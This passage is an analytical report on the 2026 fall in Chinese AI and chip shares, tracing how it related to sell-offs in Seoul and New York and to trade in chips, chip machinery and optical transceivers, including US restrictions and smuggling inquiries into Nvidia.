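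The table lists the main events by local date, so Asian reactions to an American fall appear on the next trading day. The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index, and the Philadelphia index tracks chip companies listed in the United States.

| Date | China | Elsewhere | Trigger reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | STAR50 rally under way | KOSPI −8.3% | Falling American chip shares, fear of higher US interest rates |
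| 23 June | STAR50 one day from a record | KOSPI −10.0%, Micron −13.3% | Cost of AI in America, profit-taking, SK Hynix's production plans |
| 26 June | STAR50 two trading days from its peak | KOSPI −5.8% | Doubts about memory demand and American overinvestment |
| 1–2 July | STAR50 −10.0% over two days | Philadelphia index −6%, KOSPI −7.9%, Nikkei −2.5% | Meta's plan to sell spare computing power |
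| 17 July | Shanghai Composite −3.1% | Nasdaq 100 −3.1% since 15 July | In China, CXMT's share sale; in America, several possible causes |
| 28–30 July | Innolight −15.7% on 28 July, STAR50 down over 6% on 30 July | KOSPI −10.8% on 28 July | Doubts about AI spending, competition from CXMT |
| 6 October | STAR50 in its fourth month of decline | Nasdaq at a record | None |
| 16 October | STAR50 almost 40% below its peak | Nasdaq −2.4% in afternoon trading | AI companies' debts |
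| 22 October | CSI 300 enters a bear market | Nasdaq −2.6% | AI spending and borrowing costs (reasons given for the whole month) |
| 29–30 October | STAR50 about 40% below its peak | Alphabet −13%, then Nasdaq −2.3% in early trading | Disappointing company results |
| 5 November | Hong Kong shares rally | Nasdaq −5.5% | Democratic victory in the US midterm elections |
| 6 November | STAR50 down as much as 5% during the day | Japanese chip shares fall more steeply | The previous day's losses in New York |
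| 26–27 November | STAR50 47% below its peak, then up 15% in a day | American AI shares recovering by 1 December | In China, a promise of state support |
| 4 December | ChiNext −4.5% | Nasdaq −2.4%, Nvidia −7.8% | OpenAI's flat revenue, news about Nvidia; in China, fading state support |

### June: South Korea falls first

Chinese AI shares had already fallen at times in 2026. In early February, for example, the memory-chip maker GigaDevice fell by the exchange's daily limit, according to 杜 (2026), *科技股剧烈回调，创业板指、科创综指均跌超5%*. But the run of large falls that led into China's slump began in Seoul.

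On 8 June the KOSPI closed 8.29% lower. Jun's *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026) described a broad correction in chip shares worldwide. The Korea Times' *Seoul shares down over 6% late Monday morning on tech slump* (2026) also cited worries that the US Federal Reserve would take a harder line on inflation. The KOSPI then rose about 22% in two weeks.

The index lost most of that gain on 23 June, when it fell 9.99%. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two memory-chip makers that dominate the Korean market, each fell by more than 12%. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) listed three triggers: the cost of AI data centres in the United States, SpaceX's plan to issue bonds, and falling technology shares in New York. Jun's *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (2026) put more weight on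 foreign investors taking profits. The two accounts are compatible, since a little bad news can prompt investors with large gains to sell.

The selling then moved from Seoul to New York. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, lost 13.3% later that day after a report that SK Hynix was slowing its expansion in high-bandwidth memory, the type used with AI chips. StockStory's *Why Micron (MU) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) argued that investors had misread the report. SK Hynix was shifting capacity to ordinary memory, which shortages had made more profitable, and the shift did not imply weaker demand for AI. Micron's shares had roughly quadrupled since January, so profit-taking may have mattered more than the report. Nvidia fell only about 3.6%.

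None of this stopped the Chinese rally. The STAR50 rose almost 4% on 24 June and set a record.

Micron's shares recovered more than 15% on 25 June after the company reported record results, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as mega-cap tech weakness offsets chip rally* (2026). The next day, however, South Korea's KOSPI index fell so fast that the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, and it closed 5.81% lower, according to Jun's *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026). Foreign investors feared weaker demand for memory chips and too much AI investment by America's largest technology companies, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

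China's slump cannot have caused the June falls, because it began later. Doubts about AI spending were already moving share prices in Seoul while the STAR50 was setting records, and the same doubts later hurt Chinese shares.

### July: chip shares fall together

The STAR50's decline began with a 2.48% loss on 1 July. A much larger fall followed in New York later that day, after investors learned that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned a cloud business that would sell some of its computing power. Meta's shares jumped because the plan promised a return on its AI spending, but shares in companies that sell data-centre equipment fell. The Philadelphia index lost 6%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk lost more than 10%, according to 金融界's *A股收评* (2026).

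The plan hurt suppliers because it suggested that a large customer might already have more equipment than it needed. Ling, a managing director at the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée, said in 杜's report that Meta might lack good uses for the spare capacity or might have built too much. Ling expected Korean and Japanese hardware suppliers in particular to suffer.

Asian chip shares fell heavily on 2 July. The STAR50 lost 7.7%, the KOSPI 7.89% and Japan's Nikkei 225 2.47%. 中华网 reported that SK Hynix lost about $160 billion in market value and that mainland shares followed America's overnight losses. About three-quarters of the STAR50's two-day fall therefore came after the sell-off in New York. China's slump may have started at home on 1 July, but foreign news made it much worse within a day.

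Hong Kong's market rose on 2 July as large internet companies recovered, according to The Star's *China stocks hit three-week low as chipmakers tumble; Hong Kong shares rebound* (2026). New York had a similar split, where Meta's shares rose while its suppliers' shares fell. Investors were selling AI hardware makers rather than technology or Chinese stocks in general.

Chinese and Korean shares did not always move together. On 7 July, Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit had risen about 19-fold from a year earlier, more than analysts expected. Its shares still fell by more than 6% at one point, pulling the KOSPI down by more than 4%. Mainland memory-chip shares fell too, but makers of chip equipment and AI chips rose, with MetaX gaining more than 15%, according to 董 in *沪指跌超1%失守4000点，半导体产业链逆势活跃*. By then, the Philadelphia index was almost 12% below its high. Michael Wilson,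 a strategist at Morgan Stanley, saw money moving from chipmakers to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

On 17 July the Shanghai Composite fell 3.05% to its lowest level in almost 11 months. The reported trigger was a plan by CXMT, the Chinese memory-chip maker, to raise $8.6 billion by selling shares. RYT9 reported that investors worried this and other large listings would draw money out of a market already under pressure. New listings featured more in that day's coverage than in later explanations of the whole slump. American technology shares also fell that week, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, but the cause of their fall is uncertain.

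State-backed buying briefly gave the market some relief. A large fund that tracks the STAR50 took in a record 13.8 billion yuan ($2 billion), according to The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026), and the index rose on 21 July.

CXMT's shares rose more than fivefold on their debut in Shanghai on 27 July. The next day the KOSPI fell 10.84%, its largest loss in the table, with SK Hynix down 14.65% and Samsung 13.39%. Lee (2026), in *'Black Tuesday'*, named two immediate causes: American chip shares had fallen overnight, and CXMT's debut had increased fears that Korean memory makers would face stronger Chinese competition. High share prices and tension in the Middle East had already made investors nervous.

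Reports of share falls in both China and South Korea mentioned CXMT, but for different reasons. Investors in Shanghai feared that its listing would draw money away from other shares, while those in Seoul feared that the new funds would help it take customers from Samsung and SK Hynix. The losses in Seoul tied to this fear came from a Chinese company's success in raising money, not from the fall in Chinese shares.

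Shares in suppliers of data-centre parts also plunged in China on 28 July. Innolight fell 15.69% and Eoptolink 17.13%. RYT9 attributed the selling to rising AI spending and uncertain returns. Two days later the STAR50 fell by more than 6% to its lowest level since late April. 中财网's *半导体芯片股重挫超14% 资金轮动消费地产板块* (2026) described worldwide selling of AI shares, in which investors who had borrowed to buy them were taking profits and reducing their positions. Money moved into Chinese consumer and property shares.

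By the end of July the STAR50 had lost 30%, according to Caixin figures cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). The CSI 300 fell 9.6% that month, its worst month since January 2016. The KOSPI fell at least as far as the STAR50, losing 34% between 22 June and 28 July.

It is hard to treat July as the start of a Chinese crash that later spread, because Korea's losses began earlier and were just as deep. Chinese investors were also watching the Korean market closely. According to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *科创50指数半日跌超6%，半导体芯片、算力硬件股集体下挫* (2026), South Korea had had nine automatic trading halts by 29 July, and China's technology sector was following Korean shares instead of American ones.

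### August to early October: China diverges from America

After July, the Chinese and American markets diverged. The CSI 300 began a 12-week losing streak, according to International Business Times, and the STAR50 kept falling. The Nasdaq reached its record close on 6 October. On 15 October it was below that record but still more than 5% above its 25 June level, while the STAR50 was down almost 40% from its peak.

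The Philadelphia index is a closer match for the STAR50 than the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many companies that have little to do with chips. The Philadelphia index did not reach a six-month low until 5 November, so American chip shares must have stayed above their July lows through the summer and most of the autumn. The STAR50 was already well below its July low by mid-October.

The gap between the two markets in August and September is evidence against a fast spillover, because heavy losses in Shanghai had plenty of time to drag down American AI shares. A common shock doesn't explain these months well either, unless it hurt Chinese shares much more because they were more expensive. Causes specific to China probably mattered most in these months.

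### October: America's doubts about debt and spending

The American sell-off began on 16 October, as investors worried about how much AI companies had borrowed to build data centres. The Nasdaq was down 2.4% that afternoon and heading for its first weekly loss in five weeks. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power and often depend on debt, fell especially hard, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street*.

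China's shares had crashed by then, but rising American interest rates explain the timing better. Rates had climbed late in the summer, which made borrowing more expensive for neoclouds and would have hurt them whatever happened in Shanghai.

The Nasdaq lost another 2.58% on 22 October, the day the CSI 300 entered a bear market. Shanghai closed hours before New York opened, so the order fits a spillover from China. But in a report published by The Korea Times, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026), Reuters cited higher spending forecasts from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon and rising borrowing costs to explain October's losses. It did not include Chinese share prices among the reasons.

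Those concerns grew when the largest companies reported results. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October, their worst drop on record, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Its search advertising business had disappointed investors who were already worried about its cash flow. Meta's plan to raise a record $97.5 billion led to fears that new shares would reduce existing shareholders' stakes and that other technology giants would also need outside money.

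On the morning of 30 October the Nasdaq fell another 2.3%, and Intel's shares opened almost 29% lower. CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points* blamed weak results from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. Microsoft and SpaceX reported better results, which suggested that some AI spending was starting to pay off. Investors were judging companies partly on their own results, which a general panic about Chinese shares would not explain.

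The sums help explain why results mattered so much. J.P. Morgan expected worldwide capital spending on AI (lasting assets such as data centres and chips) to reach $900 billion in 2026. By 30 October, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 5.8% for the month, losing more than $2 trillion in market value. Chinese AI shares had lost $480 billion since the summer, less than a quarter as much, although their percentage fall was far larger.

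### The US midterm elections

Accounts of 4 November, the day after the elections, appear to conflict. One Straits Times headline reported a stock rally, while *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, described a rout in data-centre shares.

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, withstood the selling on 4 November. Because indexes give more weight to larger companies, Amazon and Alphabet can keep an index up while many smaller data-centre companies fall. The rout was confined to part of the AI sector that day and spread to the rest a day later.

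On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, which put it in a correction, almost 12% below its October record. The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or $2.5 trillion. Chip shares fell the most, with the Philadelphia index down 12%, Nvidia 9% and its rival AMD 17%. This time the hyperscalers fell too, though Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2% each.

Reuters traced the selling to the Democratic Party's sweeping victory. Investors expected more scrutiny of AI. Democrats had also won many governorships, which could make it harder to get permission for new data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Delays would reduce orders for chips and hurt neoclouds that had borrowed against future growth. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost at least half their value since 6 October.

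An American election is one of the clearest triggers in the sequence that came from outside China, though China's slump could have made investors quicker to sell.

Asian markets responded differently to the two days of selling. After the data-centre rout of 4 November, Korean and Japanese shares fell significantly, but Hong Kong shares rallied as investors moved from makers of AI hardware to Chinese internet companies. So Chinese technology shares could benefit from trouble in American AI, at least when investors were only switching between types of company.

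On 6 November, the day after the wider sell-off, an index of AI companies in Hong Kong lost 4%, while the broader Hang Seng fell 1%. The STAR50 also dropped. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told International Business Times that China could not "completely escape the fallout from Wall Street".

The order of the sell-offs, their reported cause and the pattern of losses all suggest that the fall spread from New York to Shanghai. Some investors probably sold because American prices had fallen, while others may have sold because they expected Chinese suppliers of data-centre parts to lose American orders.

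### Late November and 4 December

American AI shares were recovering around the time the STAR50 rebounded on 27 November. The Nasdaq gained 1.31% on 1 December as AI shares continued to recover from November's losses, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). AMD rose 8.4% that day after Waymo chose its processors for driverless taxis.

The two recoveries had different reported causes, with state support behind the one in China and company news helping shares in America.

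The next sell-off came on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was missing its internal revenue targets. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of about $50 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That figure had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Customers had responded weakly to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

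OpenAI's revenue matters to other companies because OpenAI buys vast amounts of computing power. If its revenue stops growing, it may struggle to pay for the data centres that cloud companies and chipmakers are building expecting its business.

The news affected Asian markets first. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss during trading in Tokyo. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Newsday, linked the reversal to the OpenAI report. Chinese technology shares also fell, which RYT9 had attributed to fading state support.

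Shares in New York fell hours later, with the Nasdaq closing down 2.37% and Nvidia down 7.81%. Investors had also learned that Nvidia was likely to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, a day after senators questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips. Broadcom, AMD and CoreWeave also fell sharply, but shares outside technology held up much better.

A weak report on American jobs came out the same morning. It probably did not cause the AI losses, because it reduced fears of higher interest rates, and that normally helps expensive technology shares.

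By the clock, then, Asian shares fell before American ones on 4 December, even though the main trigger was news about an American company.

Over the whole period, the STAR50 fell much further than the Nasdaq. On 4 December, the Nasdaq closed 4.6% below its 25 June close. On 2 December, the STAR50 closed about 30% below its 24 June level, even after its rebound.

### Did reports of foreign falls blame China's slump?

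Reuters, the Associated Press, CBS News and Xinhua attributed the American falls of October, November and December to debt, AI spending, company results, the elections, OpenAI and Nvidia. Neither their accounts nor the Korean reports of June and July listed the fall in Chinese shares as a cause.

Some of the explanations involved China. Korean investors worried about competition from CXMT, Nvidia's executives faced questions about chips that had ended up in China, and Kimi K3 may have hurt American technology shares. Chinese companies and government restrictions on trade with China can affect foreign markets in these ways even if Chinese share prices haven't fallen, and CXMT and Kimi K3 are signs of Chinese strength.

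The reports don't mention China's slump. This is some evidence that it didn't cause the selling in New York, because journalists did name Asian causes when they saw them. StockStory connected Micron's plunge with SK Hynix within hours, and Lee linked the KOSPI's fall to a share debut in Shanghai the day before. If traders in New York had been selling because of the STAR50, at least one of the detailed reports of October or November would probably have mentioned it.

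ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) described Chinese technology shares as among the biggest casualties of a global AI downturn, which puts the global downturn first. That order fits 2 July and 6 November, but not most of the STAR50's losses, which came before the Nasdaq reached its October record.

Daily market reports show sudden shocks more reliably than gradual ones. Reporters tend to write about the news that traders are discussing, and would easily miss a fund that sold American shares over several weeks to cover losses in China, or an investor who became more cautious about Nvidia after watching Cambricon fall. The order of the sell-offs makes a sudden spillover from Shanghai to New York unlikely, but does not rule out a slow one.

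## What passed through the trade in chips and data-centre parts?

Losses spread more slowly through trade than through share prices. If Chinese companies began ordering fewer foreign chips in August, their suppliers might not report weaker sales until November. Company accounts could therefore show a spillover that daily market reports miss.

Nvidia's accounts showed little sign that the fall in China's AI stocks had spread through this trade. Its sales had doubled in a year, and its latest forecast assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. The clearest effect was on Chinese makers of data-centre parts, whose shares fell partly because of American moves against their products.

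### Would Chinese companies buy less?

A Chinese company whose shares have halved still has the same cash and can pay for the machines it has ordered. Foreign suppliers lose sales only if the company then buys less, which is most likely when it had planned to pay by selling new shares. A company worth 100 billion yuan that wants to raise 10 billion yuan for equipment must issue new shares equal to 10% of its existing ones. If its share price first falls by 40%, it must issue almost 17%, and its owners may prefer to wait.

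China's largest buyers of AI computing power depend less on selling shares. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's creator, can build data centres with the money they earn from online shopping, games and advertising. ByteDance is privately owned, while Alibaba and Tencent trade in Hong Kong, where internet shares rose on some of the days when mainland chip shares plunged.

Many of the companies with the heaviest losses compete with foreign suppliers. If the slump forced Moore Threads and MetaX to spend less on research, for example, Nvidia might face weaker competition. Chip factories, by contrast, buy much of their machinery from foreign suppliers.

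In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. For these three big buyers, the figures add up to about 364 billion yuan ($55 billion) a year, or $14 billion a quarter.

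All three figures predate the slump, so they don't show whether the companies spent less after July. But we can use them to estimate the most that a cut could have hurt Nvidia, which took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Data centres also need land, buildings and power, so the companies couldn't have spent their whole budgets on Nvidia's products. Even if they had, a 30% cut would have cost Nvidia about $4 billion a quarter, or 3.5% of its revenue. If their budgets had doubled since those announcements, the loss would have been 7%.

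### Nvidia's results

Nvidia's revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter, Nvidia reported on 17 November. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The quarter began in late July, so these sales grew while Chinese AI shares were falling.

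Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. The forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A drop in official Chinese orders for AI chips therefore could not make Nvidia miss its forecast. The US government had allowed sales of one advanced chip, the H200, to China, and any such sales would add to the forecast revenue.

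The forecast looks stronger than it is because the quarter has an extra week. Weekly revenue would rise only 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. But Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests it expected demand to keep growing. Those commitments would become a burden if American customers cut their orders. A cut by Chinese customers would matter far less.

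Strong sales don't prove that Chinese demand held up. Nvidia's customers order months ahead, and demand elsewhere was growing fast enough to hide a sizeable fall in Chinese demand. When chips are scarce, a supplier can also find another buyer for those a Chinese customer no longer wants.

### The makers of chip machinery

Companies that make chip-making machines depend more on China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that add and remove thin layers of material.

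The loss from a fall in Chinese orders is easy to estimate:

share of revenue lost = China's share of revenue × cut in Chinese orders

The table applies a 30% cut to figures from the companies' accounts before the slump, and to Nvidia's latest forecast.

| Company and period | China's share of sales | Sales lost after a 30% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 13% | 3.9% |
| Nvidia, forecast for the quarter to January 2027 (data-centre computing only) | 0% | 0% |
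| Applied Materials, year to October 2025 | about 30% | 9% |
| ASML, 2025 (machines only) | about 33% | 10% |
| Lam Research, year to June 2025 | about 34% | 10% |

Profits would fall by a larger percentage than sales, because factories and research cost much the same however many machines a company sells. A hypothetical company with sales of 100, fixed costs of 40 and other costs of 30 that rise and fall in proportion to sales would make a profit of 30. If it lost 9% of its sales, its other costs would fall to 27.3 and its profit to 23.7, a drop of 21%.

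A real fall in these companies' Chinese sales would still be weak evidence of a spillover. ASML said in October 2025, months before the slump, that it expected its Chinese sales to fall significantly in 2026. American export rules restrict what all three companies may sell, and Chinese factories have been replacing foreign machines with domestic ones. Either could reduce orders even if the STAR50 were rising.

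The memory-chip maker CXMT sold shares in July, early in the slump, and could spend the money on machinery however its shares performed afterwards. Companies that had hoped to list in the autumn are the most likely to have postponed purchases. Chip factories take a long time to plan and equip, so their suppliers might not notice any delays in orders until 2027.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are harder to fit into the table. Both sell memory to Chinese makers of phones, computers and servers, and both also have memory factories in China. Some of the memory they sell there goes into exported products, and those sales depend more on customers in America or Europe than on Chinese ones. If Chinese demand fell by 30%, a company would lose roughly 3% of its total revenue for every 10% that depends on that demand.

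### Chips that reach China unofficially

Nvidia's official figures probably understate how much it depends on Chinese demand, because some advanced AI chips have reached China despite US export restrictions.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Huang blamed the smuggling on this complicated chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Each extra buyer makes it harder for Nvidia to see where a chip ends up.

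According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that American investigators suspect of diverting advanced chips to China. Huang said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not supply. Huang first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

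One case suggests that some of the most restricted chips reached China. Two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026).

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they had rented access to advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chips stay in Southeast Asia, and the developer in China sends work to them over the internet. A company that records sales by the location or headquarters of its direct customer may count sales of these chips as Singaporean or Malaysian even if all the demand comes from China.

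A slump in China could also reduce Chinese demand for chips that is recorded as sales to other countries. If a Chinese AI lab runs short of money and stops renting servers in Malaysia, the server owner may order fewer chips. In Nvidia's accounts, that would look like weak demand in Southeast Asia.

Nobody has published a reliable total for hidden Chinese demand. If it made up 5% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure invented for illustration, it would have been worth $5.8 billion in the latest quarter. A 30% cut would then cost Nvidia $1.7 billion, or 1.5% of revenue, and none of that loss would appear in the official figure for China. Even if hidden demand were 20% of revenue, the same cut would cost 6%, which would be painful for Nvidia but small compared with its recent growth.

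Stricter enforcement could cost Nvidia more than the slump, because it could end these sales altogether. Pressure was building from several directions by early December:

- The Justice Department had issued new subpoenas, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony*.
- A Republican senator had demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told Nvidia, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.
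- The Senate committee had authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case Lutnick declined to appear on 17 December.

American law, rather than China's slump, was already putting pressure on Nvidia's shares. They lost more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager in St. Louis, said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) that investors were struggling to judge how much Congress's anger mattered.

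### The parts that America buys from China

Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink sell optical transceivers in the opposite direction. These parts sit at each end of the fibre-optic cables that link a data centre's machines. AI chips working on the same task constantly exchange data, so a large data centre can need millions of transceivers.

Chinese companies supplied about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025 and earned roughly 60% of the revenue from those used for data communications, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by Kwon (2026) in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. Innolight alone has about 27% of the market for data-centre transceivers, according to Electronics360.

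The Straits Times attributed part of the roughly 60% fall in both companies' shares to the US government's moves towards barring the companies from American data centres. Those moves were at very different legal stages.

The first restriction came in June, when the United States added Innolight to its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Innolight disputes the designation. The listing mainly affects business with the Defense Department and does not stop private data centres from buying the company's parts.

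The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and approves electronic devices for the American market, voted on 22 July to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks, as CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported. These companies include Huawei and ZTE.

On 4 August, Reuters reported a more direct threat: the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. The stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data or planting harmful software in American data centres. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Officials hoped to bring the ban into force in 2026 but could still change or abandon it (Laserfair, *US weighs import ban on Chinese optical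 modules*).

In September the FCC updated its rules to refuse approval for devices that contain certain components from companies on its list. These components process data or run software, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). The final rules left out optical transceivers, but the FCC could still ban them separately.

Four senators from both parties introduced a bill on 25 September to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026) reported. The bill, S.5548, names Innolight and Eoptolink but exempts commercial cloud data centres, the source of the two companies' recent growth. It also allows a five-year transition, and it still needed approval from both houses of Congress and the president, according to Huxiu's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026).

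| American move | Would it cover commercial data centres? | Status by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military-linked company list | No | In force for Innolight, which disputes it |
| FCC rule on components | Yes, but it leaves out transceivers | Final |
| FCC import ban on new transceiver models | Yes | Draft |
| Senate bill S.5548 | No | Introduced |

No measure had therefore stopped Innolight or Eoptolink from selling to America's large cloud companies. Their shares had fallen because investors thought one might.

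### How much of the 60% fall came from Washington?

Investors reacted at least as strongly to the mild Senate bill as to the much broader FCC draft. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) put the suppliers' August losses at $19.1 billion. On 28 September, the first trading day after the bill's introduction, Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC together lost more than 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion).

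The bill would have a tiny direct effect on sales. Analysts at the bank Citi noted that national-security systems buy only a very small part of the world's transceivers, and that investors did not think either company was deeply involved in supplying them. Huxiu blamed the scale of the fall on many investors holding the same shares at a large profit. When some sold after the holiday, falling prices triggered automatic sales by others.

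The bill also adds an American cause to those that market reports gave for the 28 September sell-off. Investors learned of all of them within the same few days, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

US policy can't explain the whole 60% fall. Innolight lost almost 16% on 28 July, a week before news of the FCC draft, and that drop was far smaller than the total. The FCC left transceivers out of its September rule, which should have helped the shares, yet in late October they were still far below their highs.

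The American threat is nevertheless one of the clearest cases of a foreign decision lowering Chinese AI shares, so the resulting losses were not part of a slump that began in China and spread to America.

### What a ban would cost American builders

A ban would raise costs in the United States whether Chinese shares were rising or falling. Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah warned that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would pay more for transceivers and get less use out of their AI chips. The underused chips could cost them much more than the higher transceiver prices, because a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars is of little use to a cluster without the transceiver that connects it.

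A shortage of transceivers can cost a data centre's owner more than a rise in their price. A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion, including $400 million for transceivers, and its equipment lasts five years. A 25% rise in transceiver prices would add $100 million, or 1%, to the cost. If a shortage delayed the opening by three months while the equipment aged, the owner would lose a twentieth of the equipment's useful life, worth about $500 million.

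Other suppliers would struggle to replace Chinese optical modules quickly. The research firm TrendForce estimates in I-Connect007 that Chinese companies have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for the modules in 2026. Switching suppliers takes 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu. Two large makers of network equipment said in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* that a ban could completely derail American data-centre construction.

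These companies buy transceivers, so they have an interest in stressing the danger. A ban on new models would also leave existing ones on sale, which would soften the initial shock. But builders of AI data centres regularly move to faster connections, so the old models would become less useful. *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* (Li, 2026) described the same risks of delayed computing clusters and idle chips.

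Some foreign companies would gain from a ban, which could raise orders for Innolight's foreign rivals. Electronics360 named the American suppliers Coherent, Lumentum and Broadcom as likely winners. Foreign component makers could lose sales in China, because Chinese transceiver makers still buy many of their most advanced optical components abroad.

America's dependence on Chinese suppliers may explain why Washington has moved cautiously. *Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026) summarised a Chinese analysis arguing that the White House prefers to act through the FCC because its measures attract less attention than the Commerce Department's. The FCC can restrict a whole category of foreign products and then exempt some companies, without naming China. On this account, the government wants to reduce that dependence without cutting off parts it still needs, including optical modules.

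Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, found that the FCC had already expanded its list from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. Transceivers could become another category, so the September reprieve gave Innolight's investors only limited comfort.

The fall in Innolight's share price has no comparable effect on American data-centre builders. Innolight's factories can keep shipping at the same price while its shares decline. Customers would notice only if the company could no longer afford to expand, and that should depend more on orders from American cloud companies than on investor sentiment in Shenzhen.

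### China's own export controls

On 16 October Beijing also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers.

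The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The Straits Times listed curbs on Chinese exports among the worries behind the slump. The draft curbs can explain very little of the STAR50's 40% fall, because the index had already lost almost that much by mid-October. But they may have contributed to the second slide in November by making investors less confident that Chinese AI companies could expand abroad.

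Foreign suppliers could feel an indirect effect. If a Chinese lab needs permission to run its best model in a Malaysian data centre, it may rent fewer servers there, and the data centre may then buy fewer Nvidia chips. The size of this effect depends on which models the final list covers.

### Could CXMT push down memory prices?

CXMT mainly makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Ordinary DRAM chips from different companies are close substitutes, so extra supply from one maker tends to lower the price every maker can charge. Samsung, SK Hynix and America's Micron would then earn less even from customers who never buy from CXMT.

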